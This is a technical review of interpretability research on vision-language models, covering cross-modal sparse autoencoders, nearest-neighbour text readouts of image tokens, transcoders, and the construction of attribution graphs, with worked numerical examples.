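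*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that image-only features outnumbered text-only features at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. The image-only share peaked at 58.1% at layer 15, so at most 41.9% of the features there were shared between images and text. Because the image-only share didn't fall steadily with depth, sharing doesn't appear to have increased steadily either, although it could still have grown if the text-only fraction shrank enough.

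Attention could also explain the rise in *Line of Sight*, even without resemblance. The text tokens came from captions, and a caption token that follows an image can attend to it. By the middle layers, attention has copied image content to the text positions, so a purely visual feature for "boots" could be active on the word "boots". The rater would see matching descriptions and call the feature multimodal. Running the same captions without their images would separate the two explanations, because a feature that represents the concept in both modalities should stay active on the text alone.

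Rajaram and colleagues also tested how well the SAEs capture the model's activations. They replaced the image tokens with their SAE reconstructions and gave the model three benchmarks of questions about images. Accuracy fell only slightly. When they replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy fell almost to chance and the answers became incoherent. They attribute this to the training data, which consisted mostly of captions, while the benchmarks use more complicated multiple-choice questions.

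The good result for image tokens is weaker evidence than it seems. If zeroing the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affects a description, even a bad reconstruction at layer 16 or 20 might do little harm. The test is informative mainly at layers 8 and 12.

The steering vectors provide better evidence. Rajaram and colleagues searched for small sets of SAE features whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as the vector between two ImageNet classes. Fewer than 100 features gave a good approximation, and sums of 20 steered the model about as well as the original vectors. Random vectors were much harder to approximate. The features with positive weights were active on pictures of the target class, and those with negative weights on pictures of the original class. A single feature can also change the model's answer. Switching on a water-related feature at all image tokens made the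 model add a moat to its description of a cannon on dry land.

Altering a picture's pixels by gradient descent until the model named the wrong class changed hundreds of this SAE's features, and the ones that changed most had no visible connection to the new class.

### A definition of a clock and a description of one

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA 1.5 while the model captioned ImageNet pictures. They then compared the features active for the same class in text and in images. For clocks, they asked the model "What is a clock?" without an image and recorded the active features. They also showed it a picture of a clock, asked for a description without using the word "clock", and recorded the features active during its response. For nearly every class they examined,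 the top 1% of features from the two runs overlapped substantially.

Two random sets, each containing 1% of the dictionary, would share only about 1% of their members, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But both sets come from text positions. In the second run, the features come from the words of the model's response, which will probably mention a clock if the picture shows one. The same overlap would appear even if the image tokens never resembled text at any layer, as long as the model recognized the object.

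Some of the shared features may also have nothing to do with clocks, because the definition and the description are both explanatory English prose written by the same model. Comparing the definition of a clock with the description of a violin would show how much of the overlap comes from this similarity in the writing. Olson and colleagues present the result as qualitative and preliminary.

A second experiment did use image tokens, with one SAE trained on the projector's output and another on layer 6. The same core regions of the picture activated features in both SAEs, and additional regions did so at layer 6. This suggests that image content keeps its position through the first layers, but it doesn't show whether that content is represented the way text is.

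### Features that come in pairs

A count of shared features can miss a connection between the modalities, because an SAE may learn one feature for photographs of giraffes and another for sentences about them. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for such pairs. Its SAEs were trained on embeddings of COCO images and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. These embeddings come from the space that images and text share in each model, rather than from the layers of a language model that writes answers.

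Their modality score for a feature i compares its average activation on images with its average activation on text:

modality_i = E_image[z_i] / (E_image[z_i] + E_text[z_i])

A score of 1 means the feature is active only on images, 0 means only on text, and 0.5 means equally on both. In all four models, the scores cluster at 0 and 1. Weighting each feature by its average activation makes this pattern even clearer, so the features that contribute most to the reconstruction are active almost entirely on one modality.

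The Bridge Score looks at two features at once. For feature i in an image and feature j in the matching caption, it is

bridge_ij = E_pairs[z_i(image) · z_j(caption)] × cos(d_i, d_j)

where d_i and d_j are the features' directions in the decoder. The first factor is high if the two features are active on matching images and captions. The second is high if their directions are close.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, one for modality (positive for images, negative for text) and one for "giraffe". The dictionary has two features:

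- P = (0.28, 0.96), which leans slightly towards images
- C = (−0.28, 0.96), which leans slightly towards text

A photograph of a giraffe has the embedding (0.28, 0.96), and its caption has (−0.28, 0.96). The photograph's inner product is 1 with P and 0.84 with C. If the SAE keeps only the largest entry, the photograph's code is (1, 0) and, by symmetry, the caption's code is (0, 1).

In a set of four image-caption pairs, two are about giraffes and two activate neither feature. P has an average activation of 0.5 on images and 0 on captions, so its modality score is 1. C's modality score is 0, so neither feature counts as shared. The product of P's activation on the image and C's activation on the caption is 1 for two pairs and 0 for the other two, which averages to 0.5. The cosine between the two features' directions is 0.84, so their Bridge Score is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. P's Bridge Score with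 itself is 0, because P is never active on a caption.

The example also shows why the features look so separate. C's direction fits the photograph almost as well as P's, but the SAE keeps only the largest entry. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the SAE projection effect. They tested each feature's direction as a classifier to distinguish images from text. Many directions did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though their features were active on only one modality.

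The Bridge Score doesn't subtract the score expected by chance. If the four captions were shuffled at random, the expected product would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the score would still be 0.21. Two features that are active on almost everything can therefore score high without being related in meaning, as long as their directions are close. Comparing each score with its value on shuffled pairs would correct for this.

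SAE training also favors splitting a concept into separate image and text features when the dictionary has room, because this lowers the reconstruction error. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) presents a formal model in which an image and its caption share one sparse code, but concept i has the direction φ_i in images and ψ_i in text. In the giraffe example, a single feature with the direction (0, 1) would leave a squared error of 0.28², or about 0.08, on each embedding. Two features would leave no error, and only one of them has to be active at a time.

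The loss of an ordinary joint SAE doesn't reward sharing features between images and text, so a shared feature reflects the model itself, provided that copied image content isn't the cause. Separate features are weaker evidence of separate meanings, because the loss can produce them even when a concept's image and text directions are close. For the same reason, transcoders trained on both modalities, which researchers use in attribution graphs, can split a concept into an image feature and a text feature.

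In LLaVA-NeXT, however, splitting is probably only part of the explanation. If the text direction for a class were as close to the image direction as C is to P, adding it to the image tokens should have shifted the answer at least a little. CLIP-type models are trained to place matching images and captions close together, but LLaVA-NeXT's training loss has no term that does this for the layers of its language model.

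Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that the most used features are much more stable than the rest. They trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starts, and the average similarity between the dictionaries was only 0.16. For the 512 most used of the 4,096 features, which account for about 99% of the total activation, it was 0.92. When they varied the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image, the dictionaries gained features for whichever modality was more common, but the most used features stayed much the same.

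*Line of Sight* samples features at random, which gives a rare feature, such as one for yaks, the same weight as one that is active on half of all images. The overlap it measures may therefore depend partly on the mixture of training tokens and on which rare features the SAE learned. Weighting each feature by its average activation would make results easier to compare between studies.

### When the training objective asks for sharing

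Some methods build shared features into the design. The clearest case is *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which connects the vision encoder DINOv2 to Vicuna 7B and keeps both frozen. One sparse encoder processes the original image features, a version of them adapted for the language model, and text states from Vicuna. Each of the three has its own decoder, so they can share a code while their decoder directions differ, as in the formal model with φ and ψ.

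A common code doesn't guarantee that a feature means the same thing in an image and in a caption, so Shen and colleagues added losses that push it to. One loss matches whole images with their captions. Another works on individual features. It uses the correlation C_kj, across matching pairs, between the response of feature k to the image and the response of feature j to the caption, and includes the terms

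λ_diag/q · Σ_k (1 − C_kk)² + λ_off/q² · Σ_{k≠j} C_kj²

for q sampled features. These terms are zero when every feature responds to an image and its caption in perfect step and is uncorrelated with all other features. A shared feature in SAVERA is what the training asked for, so it can't show that DINOv2 and Vicuna had the concept in common beforehand. Computed on an SAE trained without these losses, the same correlation C_kk would be a good measure of sharing that was already there.

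SAVERA can show whether forced sharing is useful and what its drawbacks are. Without the shared sparse encoder, agreement with human captions (CIDEr) fell from 0.562 to 0.538, and the sentence-level rate of invented objects rose from 9.1% to 12.2%. But the adapted image features had lost some visual information. They scored 65.5% on a test of spatial relations, compared with 76.1% for the original features, and 59.8% on object recognition, compared with 66.6%. Shen and colleagues therefore feed the original features back in before the language model writes its answer. The adaptation also involves a learned nonlinear map, so the alignment losses may not explain the whole drop in scores.

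According to *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method called VL-SAE maps image and text representations to one set of concepts to interpret and improve their alignment. The designers again chose to use a unified set, so a concept that covers both modalities isn't independent evidence that the model had a shared representation, though it is useful for describing how well the modalities align.

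*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* applies its extra penalty only to groups of image patches, but the features also became more consistent on text. At layer 5, their score for representing a single concept in language rose from 0.872 to 0.896. This gain is therefore a side effect of using one dictionary for both. Although small, it is better evidence of structure already shared by images and text than SAVERA's alignment is.

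SAE++ imposes a hierarchy on features rather than sharing between modalities. A first SAE learns features from activations, and a second SAE learns from the first's decoder directions, so that "truck" and "jeep" can both belong to "vehicle". Zhao and colleagues trained the two together so that the second could reshape the first's features. They then measured the average similarity between features in the same group.

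For Qwen3-VL on ImageNet pictures, the similarity was 0.78. Replacing the second SAE with ordinary clustering of the first SAE's directions still gave 0.70. So most of the grouping already existed in those directions, and the joint objective sharpened it. The groups are also useful for steering. Changing all features in a group inserted the target concept into 71.0% of descriptions, compared with 59.9% for the best single feature and 10.6% without steering.

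This work provides little evidence about how images enter the language model. Zhao and colleagues took activations from the vision encoder for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. They used the language model's activations only for LLaVA, at layer 39 of the 13B version, close to its output. They list language-side representations as future work.

### Dictionaries for the vision encoder alone

Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained SAEs only on vision encoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They scored each feature by the average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. The best original unit in each CLIP layer they tested scored 0.01, whereas the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. They also showed people the images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set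 was more uniform. Over 1,000 questions, people's answers matched the score 82.8% of the time.

To steer LLaVA, they inserted an SAE after layer 22 of its CLIP encoder. They set one feature to a chosen value in every image token, decoded the result and passed it to the projector, leaving the language model unchanged. In examples from the paper's 2025 preprint, LLaVA was prompted to invent titles for scientific articles, and raising a feature for polka dots, a shipwreck or a rainbow added matching elements to the titles.

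These edits show that the encoder has a direction for the concept and that its content passes through the projector and affects the answer. They can't show whether the language model represents the concept in the same way when it reads text about it, because no text passes through this SAE. They also can't show at which layer, if any, the edited tokens come to resemble words, because the tokens go through every layer before the answer appears.

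## Reading image tokens by their nearest neighbours in text

Researchers must train an SAE and label its features before they can use it to describe an image token. A more direct method is to search for text whose vector points in a similar direction to the image token's and use that text as the description. This requires no training because the language model already computes vectors for text, but the result depends heavily on which of those vectors researchers search.

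### One procedure, three sets of reference vectors

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe two older readouts and their own as versions of one procedure. It starts with the state h of an image token at some layer and a collection of descriptions, each with a reference vector r_j:

1. Compute a score s_j = f(h, r_j) for every reference vector.
2. Find the k highest scores (Krojer and colleagues use k = 5).
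3. Return the descriptions that belong to them.

The simplest choice for r_j is the input embedding matrix, which holds the vector each vocabulary entry has when it enters the first layer. The score f is cosine similarity. Krojer and colleagues call this readout EmbeddingLens, and Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) call it EmbedLens in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*.

The logit lens uses the output matrix, which normally turns the state after the last layer into scores for the next token. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for text models in 2020. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, write it as

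LogitLens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the output matrix and norm is the model's final normalization. The result is the next-token prediction the model would make if it skipped all remaining layers.

LatentLens takes its reference vectors from words in real sentences. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs, through each language model. They stored the states of the words at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and at two layers near the end, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. An image token from any layer can match a stored state from any of these eight layers. A word's state depends on the words before it, so "clocks" has a different vector in "stone tower with gold clocks" than in a sentence about a kitchen. The description of an image token can therefore include the whole phrase.

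The table shows all three readouts for one randomly chosen patch at layer 16 of a VLM that joins the CLIP encoder to the OLMo-7B language model.

| Reference vectors | Three nearest descriptions |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | "him", "men", "Boys" |
| Output matrix (logit lens) | "minority", "mostly", "oya" |
| Words in sentences (LatentLens) | "man with balding head standing near cart"; a phrase about diners making a toast; "older man sitting on wooden bench" |

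The patch presumably shows a man. The input embeddings give the general idea, and LatentLens adds details that may be wrong. Krojer and colleagues checked 50 cases where the matched word fitted to see whether the words before it improved the description. Those preceding words improved it in 64% of cases and were misleading in 8%.

The logit lens does badly here partly because it uses the output matrix, which is meant for predicting the next token. On a patch that contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". Punctuation and function words can also hide content words. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches at layers 26 to 28 decoded to commas, "a" and "in". Words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" appeared only after a component common to text was removed.

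In some models, the logit lens works from the middle layers on. For example, in *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches on a plate decode to nothing useful in early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" in later ones. But *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that only 23.7% of the patches on an object gave the object's correct name, even in the best layer for each image. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 6.5% of the image tokens did. Results like these made it look as if image tokens come to resemble text only late in the model.

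### LatentLens on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector. They also tested six off-the-shelf VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters.

GPT-5 judged a sample of 100 patches per model, using the five nearest words from each readout at several layers. It also saw the image, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours. An image token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged at least one of the five words to be related to the image. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.

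In the nine trained models, LatentLens stayed between 60% and 85% at nearly every layer. The input embeddings gave 34% to 62% with OLMo but less than 20% with Qwen2, so studying only one of these language models would have been misleading about the input-embedding readout. DINOv2 did about as well as the encoders trained on captions, as it did in the SAE experiments on Gemma by Kravets and colleagues.

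An average of only 33% to 35% of image tokens are interpretable in two of the off-the-shelf models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that most image tokens are interpretable in all models and layers.

To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 instances by hand. GPT-5's labels matched theirs in 84.4% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So the judge applies the criterion roughly as people do, but the criterion is generous. A word passes if it names something elsewhere in the picture or is loosely related to the scene. Each token also has five chances to pass, which raises the score just as three labels per image raise the matching rate for SAEs.

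Two of the paper's ablations show roughly how high the score can get without much real resemblance. After only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, 11.7% of image tokens passed. When Krojer and colleagues trained a VLM only to classify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, about 38% passed, mostly with generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The second result is more worrying because these words fit almost any photograph. The VLM trained on captions with the same encoder and language model scored 72.3%, which leaves a large difference to explain.

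The comparison with the older readouts isn't entirely fair either, because all of LatentLens's reference vectors come from descriptions of pictures, whereas the other two methods search the whole vocabulary, including fragments of code. For one patch in Qwen2 with CLIP, LatentLens returned phrases about a chimney, a building and a roof, while the nearest input embeddings included ".isRequired". Some of LatentLens's advantage may come from having fewer irrelevant words to choose from. Krojer and colleagues don't report results for the older readouts with the vocabulary restricted to words in the captions.

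### Early image tokens resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens also shows which layer's text an image token resembles most. In OLMo with SigLIP, when an image token has just left the projector, most of its nearest neighbours come from layer 8, although one would expect them to come from the first layers. From about layer 8 on, image tokens are closest to text from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, image tokens at every depth best match text from layer 16.

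Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. In the trained models, the matches are typically with layers 8 to 16. All six off-the-shelf VLMs show a similar jump, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it reaches only layer 4. These layer numbers are approximate because the index skips some layers, including all those between 8 and 16.

An image token's nearest neighbour can also be quite dissimilar to it. At layer 16, the cosine similarity between the two clusters around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4 in some models. A cosine of 0.4, or an angle of 66 degrees, is far more similarity than two random directions in 4,000 dimensions would have, but most of the image token's vector still lies outside its neighbour's direction.

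Krojer and colleagues suggest this happens because the vision encoder has already combined information from across the picture. An image token therefore enters the language model resembling a word's vector after several layers of processing, when that vector reflects the word's context.

The image tokens then change little for many layers. In the nine trained models, an image token's similarity to its own starting vector often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while a text token's often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) also found that image tokens change slowly in the first ten of PaliGemma-3B's 18 layers. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model changed during visual training, an image token's similarity to its starting vector eventually drops to 0.10.

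The stability arises partly because image tokens are longer vectors than text tokens in all nine models, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Each block normalizes its input, so a longer vector doesn't get a proportionally larger update. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 100 by only about half a degree.

Fan and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B by multiplying the image tokens by 0.01 before the first layer. The early layers then changed the image tokens about as actively as they change text, but the model understood images less well. The image tokens' original length apparently protects them from layers that would otherwise damage them.

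Another experiment, by Shanbhag and colleagues, is weaker evidence for stability than it looks. They copied states from layers 2 to 4 of PaliGemma into layers 15 to 17 and measured the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions, which is 0 if nothing changes. It was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They conclude that image tokens undergo little or no transformation, but the divergence would also be small if the model barely used image tokens in its last layers, however much the tokens had changed.

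### Can early readability and late alignment both be right?

LatentLens finds words that fit image tokens from the projector's output onwards, but Venhoff and colleagues found with SAEs that image tokens start to look like text only around layer 18 of 26. The two methods make different comparisons, which may explain why their results differ.

An SAE for layer 2 contains directions learned from text at layer 2. If an image token at layer 2 resembles text from layer 8 or 16, that SAE will reconstruct it badly and activate features that don't fit. SAEs for deeper layers learn from text that does resemble the image tokens, so their features match. On this account, image tokens in early layers already resemble text, but text from later layers.

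This is an inference, and none of the papers discussed here tests it. Shanbhag and colleagues cite both LatentLens and the late-alignment result, and argue that image tokens arrive with more meaning than text tokens have at that stage, but they don't use SAEs. One could test the inference by applying each layer's SAE to image tokens from all the other layers, after scaling the vectors to a common length. If the inference is right, image tokens from layer 2 should fit an SAE from the middle of the model better than they fit the layer 2 SAE.

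A mismatch between layers probably can't explain everything. If it did, SAEs should begin to work before a relative depth of 0.69, where Venhoff and colleagues saw the change, because the match with layers 8 to 16 corresponds to relative depths of about 0.25 to 0.57 in these models. At least the middle-layer SAEs should also have worked on LLaMA. But Kravets and colleagues found no convergence at any layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, even though LatentLens found 62% of image tokens interpretable in LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP and 77% with DINOv2.

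Both discrepancies could be due to vector length, which distorts the SAE measures but not cosine similarity. In LLaMA3 and Qwen2, some image tokens have lengths above 100,000. Vector length could distort even the matching rate, which uses the three strongest features anywhere in the image. These would tend to come from the longest tokens, whatever those tokens represent. Whether this happens in Gemma is unknown, because none of the 15 models in the LatentLens study uses it.

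*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports a mixture of the two findings. In a model that places image tokens in the text sequence, the image tokens have rich semantic structure in early layers, before the text tokens do, and then gradually move towards the text. The evidence is a three-dimensional projection of the states, which can't establish whether early image tokens resemble text from a later layer.

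### Some image tokens are redundant

LatentLens averages over randomly chosen patches, which hides differences between image tokens. Fan and colleagues sorted the tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B into three groups by comparing them with each other, with tokens from other images and with text:

- Sink tokens are nearly identical in every image. Some of them attract a lot of attention inside the language model without carrying anything about the picture.
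- Dead tokens, about 30% of the total, are also nearly identical across images, but they receive little attention. Their nearest input embeddings are punctuation and word fragments.
- Alive tokens, about 60%, differ between images and lie closer to text.

They then removed each group before the first layer and ran 12 benchmarks. The table shows the average score and the score for locating objects from a description.

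| Tokens removed | Average | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| Sink | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Dead | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive tokens, chosen at random | 50.1 | 48.5 |

Removing the dead tokens improved the model slightly, which is good evidence that it doesn't need them. But the division may be specific to LLaVA-1.5 and its CLIP encoder. The 13B version has nearly the same clusters, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL have none of these repetitive groups, so we can't assume that 40% of the image tokens in a current VLM are useless.

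Even image tokens that lie on an object rarely have its name among their nearest input embeddings. Fan and colleagues looked for the exact COCO label in the top five and found it for about 2% of such tokens at the input and 10% after layer 7. In the study that used GPT-5's more lenient criterion, the older readouts averaged 11% to 35% on most off-the-shelf models. A patch of dog fur that matched "brown" or "animal" but not "dog" would count as a success in that study and a failure in Fan and colleagues'.

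Fan and colleagues also tested whether image tokens need the early layers. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that image tokens entered the language model at a later layer. The average score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, slightly above the original 52.7. It fell to 51.9 when they entered at layer 8 and to 51.3 at layer 10.

This partly fits the idea that image tokens arrive in a form suited to a later layer. However, the best entry layer is lower than the layers 8 to 16 that LatentLens points to in other models, and retraining may have adapted the projector to the new entry point.

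Later processing does matter for some tasks. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues retrained the model with either the attention updates or the MLP updates of the image tokens switched off. General question answering hardly suffered, but the score for locating objects dropped from 54.0 to 37.2 in one case and 50.6 in the other. (The paper's two tables disagree about which is which. Its text says that attention matters more.)

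### Does the model use what the readouts find?

Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether LatentLens's descriptions reflect anything that affects the model's behaviour. They tried zeroing interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to publish.

One of their published results gives some reason for doubt. LLaMA3 with DINOv2 has more interpretable image tokens than LLaMA3 with SigLIP (77% against 62%) but writes much worse captions, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 7.0. A high interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to how well a VLM describes images. This doesn't show that the descriptions are irrelevant, because DINOv2 may encode less of the information needed for captions.

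Feucht and colleagues come closer to testing what the model uses, by building a readout from its own attention heads. They put random words on photographs, asked VLMs to transcribe them and identified the heads whose output most strongly promoted the right word. Disabling the top 10% of these heads destroyed the models' ability to transcribe. The heads also work on patches without writing. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers".

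An attention head applies a matrix W_V to the token it attends to and then a matrix W_O, which writes the result into the residual stream. Summing over the selected heads gives

L = Σ W_O W_V

and applying the logit lens to Lh instead of h gives the "verbalization lens". It produces fitting words from layer 0, where the plain logit lens produces mostly noise. By the LatentLens judging criterion, it does about as well as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

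Feucht and colleagues take this as evidence that image tokens are aligned with language in early layers. That is right if "aligned" means that the model's own weights can translate an image token's content into words. But if L has to translate the content first, the image token may still represent a bird in different directions from the word "bird".

The matrix can also be run backwards to edit an image. If u_c is the output vector for a word c, then v_c = L⁺u_c is the corresponding direction in an image token, where L⁺ is an approximate inverse that leaves out the weakest directions. To replace one concept with another, Feucht and colleagues changed every image token at every layer:

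h ← h − λ v_old + αλ v_new, with λ = (h · v_old) / ‖v_old‖²

Here λ measures how much of the old concept the token contains, so tokens without it stay almost unchanged, and α sets the strength of the new concept. With "ant" replaced by "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described a glossy, reddish-brown iPod resting on a plant stem, so the description kept the ant's colour and texture.

On 256 random ImageNet pictures, these directions worked better than the output vectors, with limited damage to the rest of the description. So the content that the verbalization lens finds affects Qwen3-VL's description of a picture. But the edits don't show at which depth it has this effect, because they changed all layers at once.

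## How an attribution graph is computed when the prompt contains an image

SAEs and nearest-neighbour readouts describe an image token at one layer at a time. If a feature for fur is active on an image token at layer 8 and a feature for otters at layer 20, neither method shows whether the first helped activate the second. An attribution graph traces these effects for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output words, and each edge measures how much one node directly raised or lowered another.

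The method comes from research on text models. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) worked out how to trace links between features in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into attribution graphs, which a companion paper applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yang and colleagues then adapted the graphs to images in Gemma 3 4B.

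### Why SAEs are not enough

MLP blocks make an attribution graph hard to compute. Even with one SAE for the vectors that enter a block and another for those that leave it, the path from an input feature to an output feature runs through many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinearity. A researcher can measure how a small change in an input feature changes an output feature on one prompt, but the effect may be different on the next prompt because other neurons are active.

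Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish-surname feature that activates a later feature on one input. This single observation doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature is sometimes inactive when the Polish-surname feature is active.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. From the MLP block's input x, it computes TC(x), a prediction of the block's output, and training lowers ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖². The result is a much wider MLP in which few units are active at once. Each feature reads one direction, its encoder vector (a row of W_enc), and writes another, its decoder vector (a column of W_dec). The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is then

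activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

apart from a scaling factor for normalization. The dot product depends only on the weights and so is the same for every prompt. Only the activation varies.

This advantage seems to come with little loss of interpretability or accuracy. In a blind comparison on the text model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained both transcoders and SAEs on Gemma 3 4B with 64 active features per token. The average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.049 for the transcoders and 0.048 for the SAEs. The transcoders had the harder task because they had to predict the MLP's output from its input,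 while the SAEs received the output and only had to reconstruct it.

### Building the graph

Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of Gemma's 34 MLP blocks. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features (64 for each of the residual stream's 2,560 dimensions), of which at most 48 are active at each position. This limit, called TopK, removes the need to tune a sparsity penalty and also seems to work better. In experiments by Damianos and colleagues, transcoders trained with a penalty had an FVU of 0.078, while those with 32 to 128 active features had an FVU of about 0.05. With 256 active features, the FVU rose slightly to 0.054. Allowing more active features can't make the best possible reconstruction worse, so the rise probably comes from imperfect training.

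The replacement model uses transcoders in place of the original model's MLP blocks and keeps its attention blocks. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers, so the replacement model can diverge from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer text model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. On prompts chosen to be non-trivial, even their largest version had the same most likely next token as the original model only about half the time. Per-layer transcoders, the kind Yang and colleagues use, did worse.

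Error nodes correct this drift. For every layer and position, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and record what the transcoder misses:

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

Adding this error vector back as a constant makes all activations and outputs on that prompt match the original exactly. In the graph, the error becomes a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method doesn't explain what produced it. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what led a model to refuse a request for malware in scrambled spelling, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

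Two nonlinearities still lie between one feature and the next. Attention weights depend on the states of the tokens, and normalization divides each state by a measure of its size. Researchers record both on the prompt and then hold them fixed. An attention head with fixed weights only multiplies vectors by matrices and adds them up, so everything between two features is now linear, and the effect of one on the other has an exact value. For a source s and a target t, the edge is

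A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}, with w_{s→t} = f_dec(s)ᵀ J f_enc(t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, f_dec(s) its decoder vector and f_enc(t) the target's encoder vector. J is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change at the source's layer and position affects the state at the target's layer and position. The product w is called the virtual weight because it acts like a weight between two features that are not directly connected.

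J sums all routes from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads, with each route multiplied by the attention weights along it. It leaves out routes that pass through another MLP block, which appear in the graph as chains of edges.

Because everything is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value before the ReLU:

h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

Yang and colleagues call this sum exact. Because their transcoders have biases, it is exact only if the biases have their own nodes, as in the derivation by Dunefsky and colleagues, or if h_t excludes the biases.

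### A graph small enough to check by hand

This example uses a model with two layers, a two-dimensional residual stream and one attention head that copies vectors unchanged. The model has no biases, and normalization has no effect. The prompt has two image tokens, v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 2), followed by a text token whose vector starts at zero and stays there through layer 1.

In layer 1, image token 1 gives half its attention to itself and half to image token 2. Attention therefore adds (1, 1), and the MLP block at this position receives (3, 1). A feature labelled "wet fur" has the encoder vector (1, 1), so its activation is 4. Image token 1 contributes 3 of this, because its vector arrives in full through the residual stream and at half weight through attention. Image token 2 contributes the other 1.

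The decoder vector of "wet fur" is (0, 1), so the transcoder's output is (0, 4). The real MLP block outputs (1, 3), so the error node is (1, −1). With the error added back, the state at this position after layer 1 is (3, 1) + (0, 4) + (1, −1) = (4, 4).

In layer 2, the text token attends equally to this position and itself, so it receives (2, 2). A feature labelled "otter" has the encoder vector (0, 1) and an activation of 2. The edge from "wet fur" to "otter" is the activation of "wet fur", 4, times the virtual weight. J is multiplication by the attention weight, 0.5, so the virtual weight is 0.5 × (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 0.5, and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

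The "otter" feature has the decoder vector (2, 0) and adds (4, 0), this time with no transcoder error. The final state is (6, 2). If the output vector for the word "otter" is (1, 0), the word's score is 6. The table lists every edge.

| Source | To "wet fur" | To "otter" feature | To the word "otter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Image token 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Wet fur" | | 2 | 0 |
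| Error node | | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Otter" feature | | | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The main path runs from image token 1 through the "wet fur" and "otter" features to the word. But a quarter of the word's score comes directly from image token 1, through attention alone. The error node lowers the "otter" feature's activation and raises the word's score, and the graph does not show why.

The graph also predicts that removing "wet fur" would lower the input to the "otter" feature from 2 to 0, and the word's score from 6 to 2.

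### Pruning, and grouping by hand

Even a short text prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights of each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path from a node to the output, and add up these products to get the node's influence.

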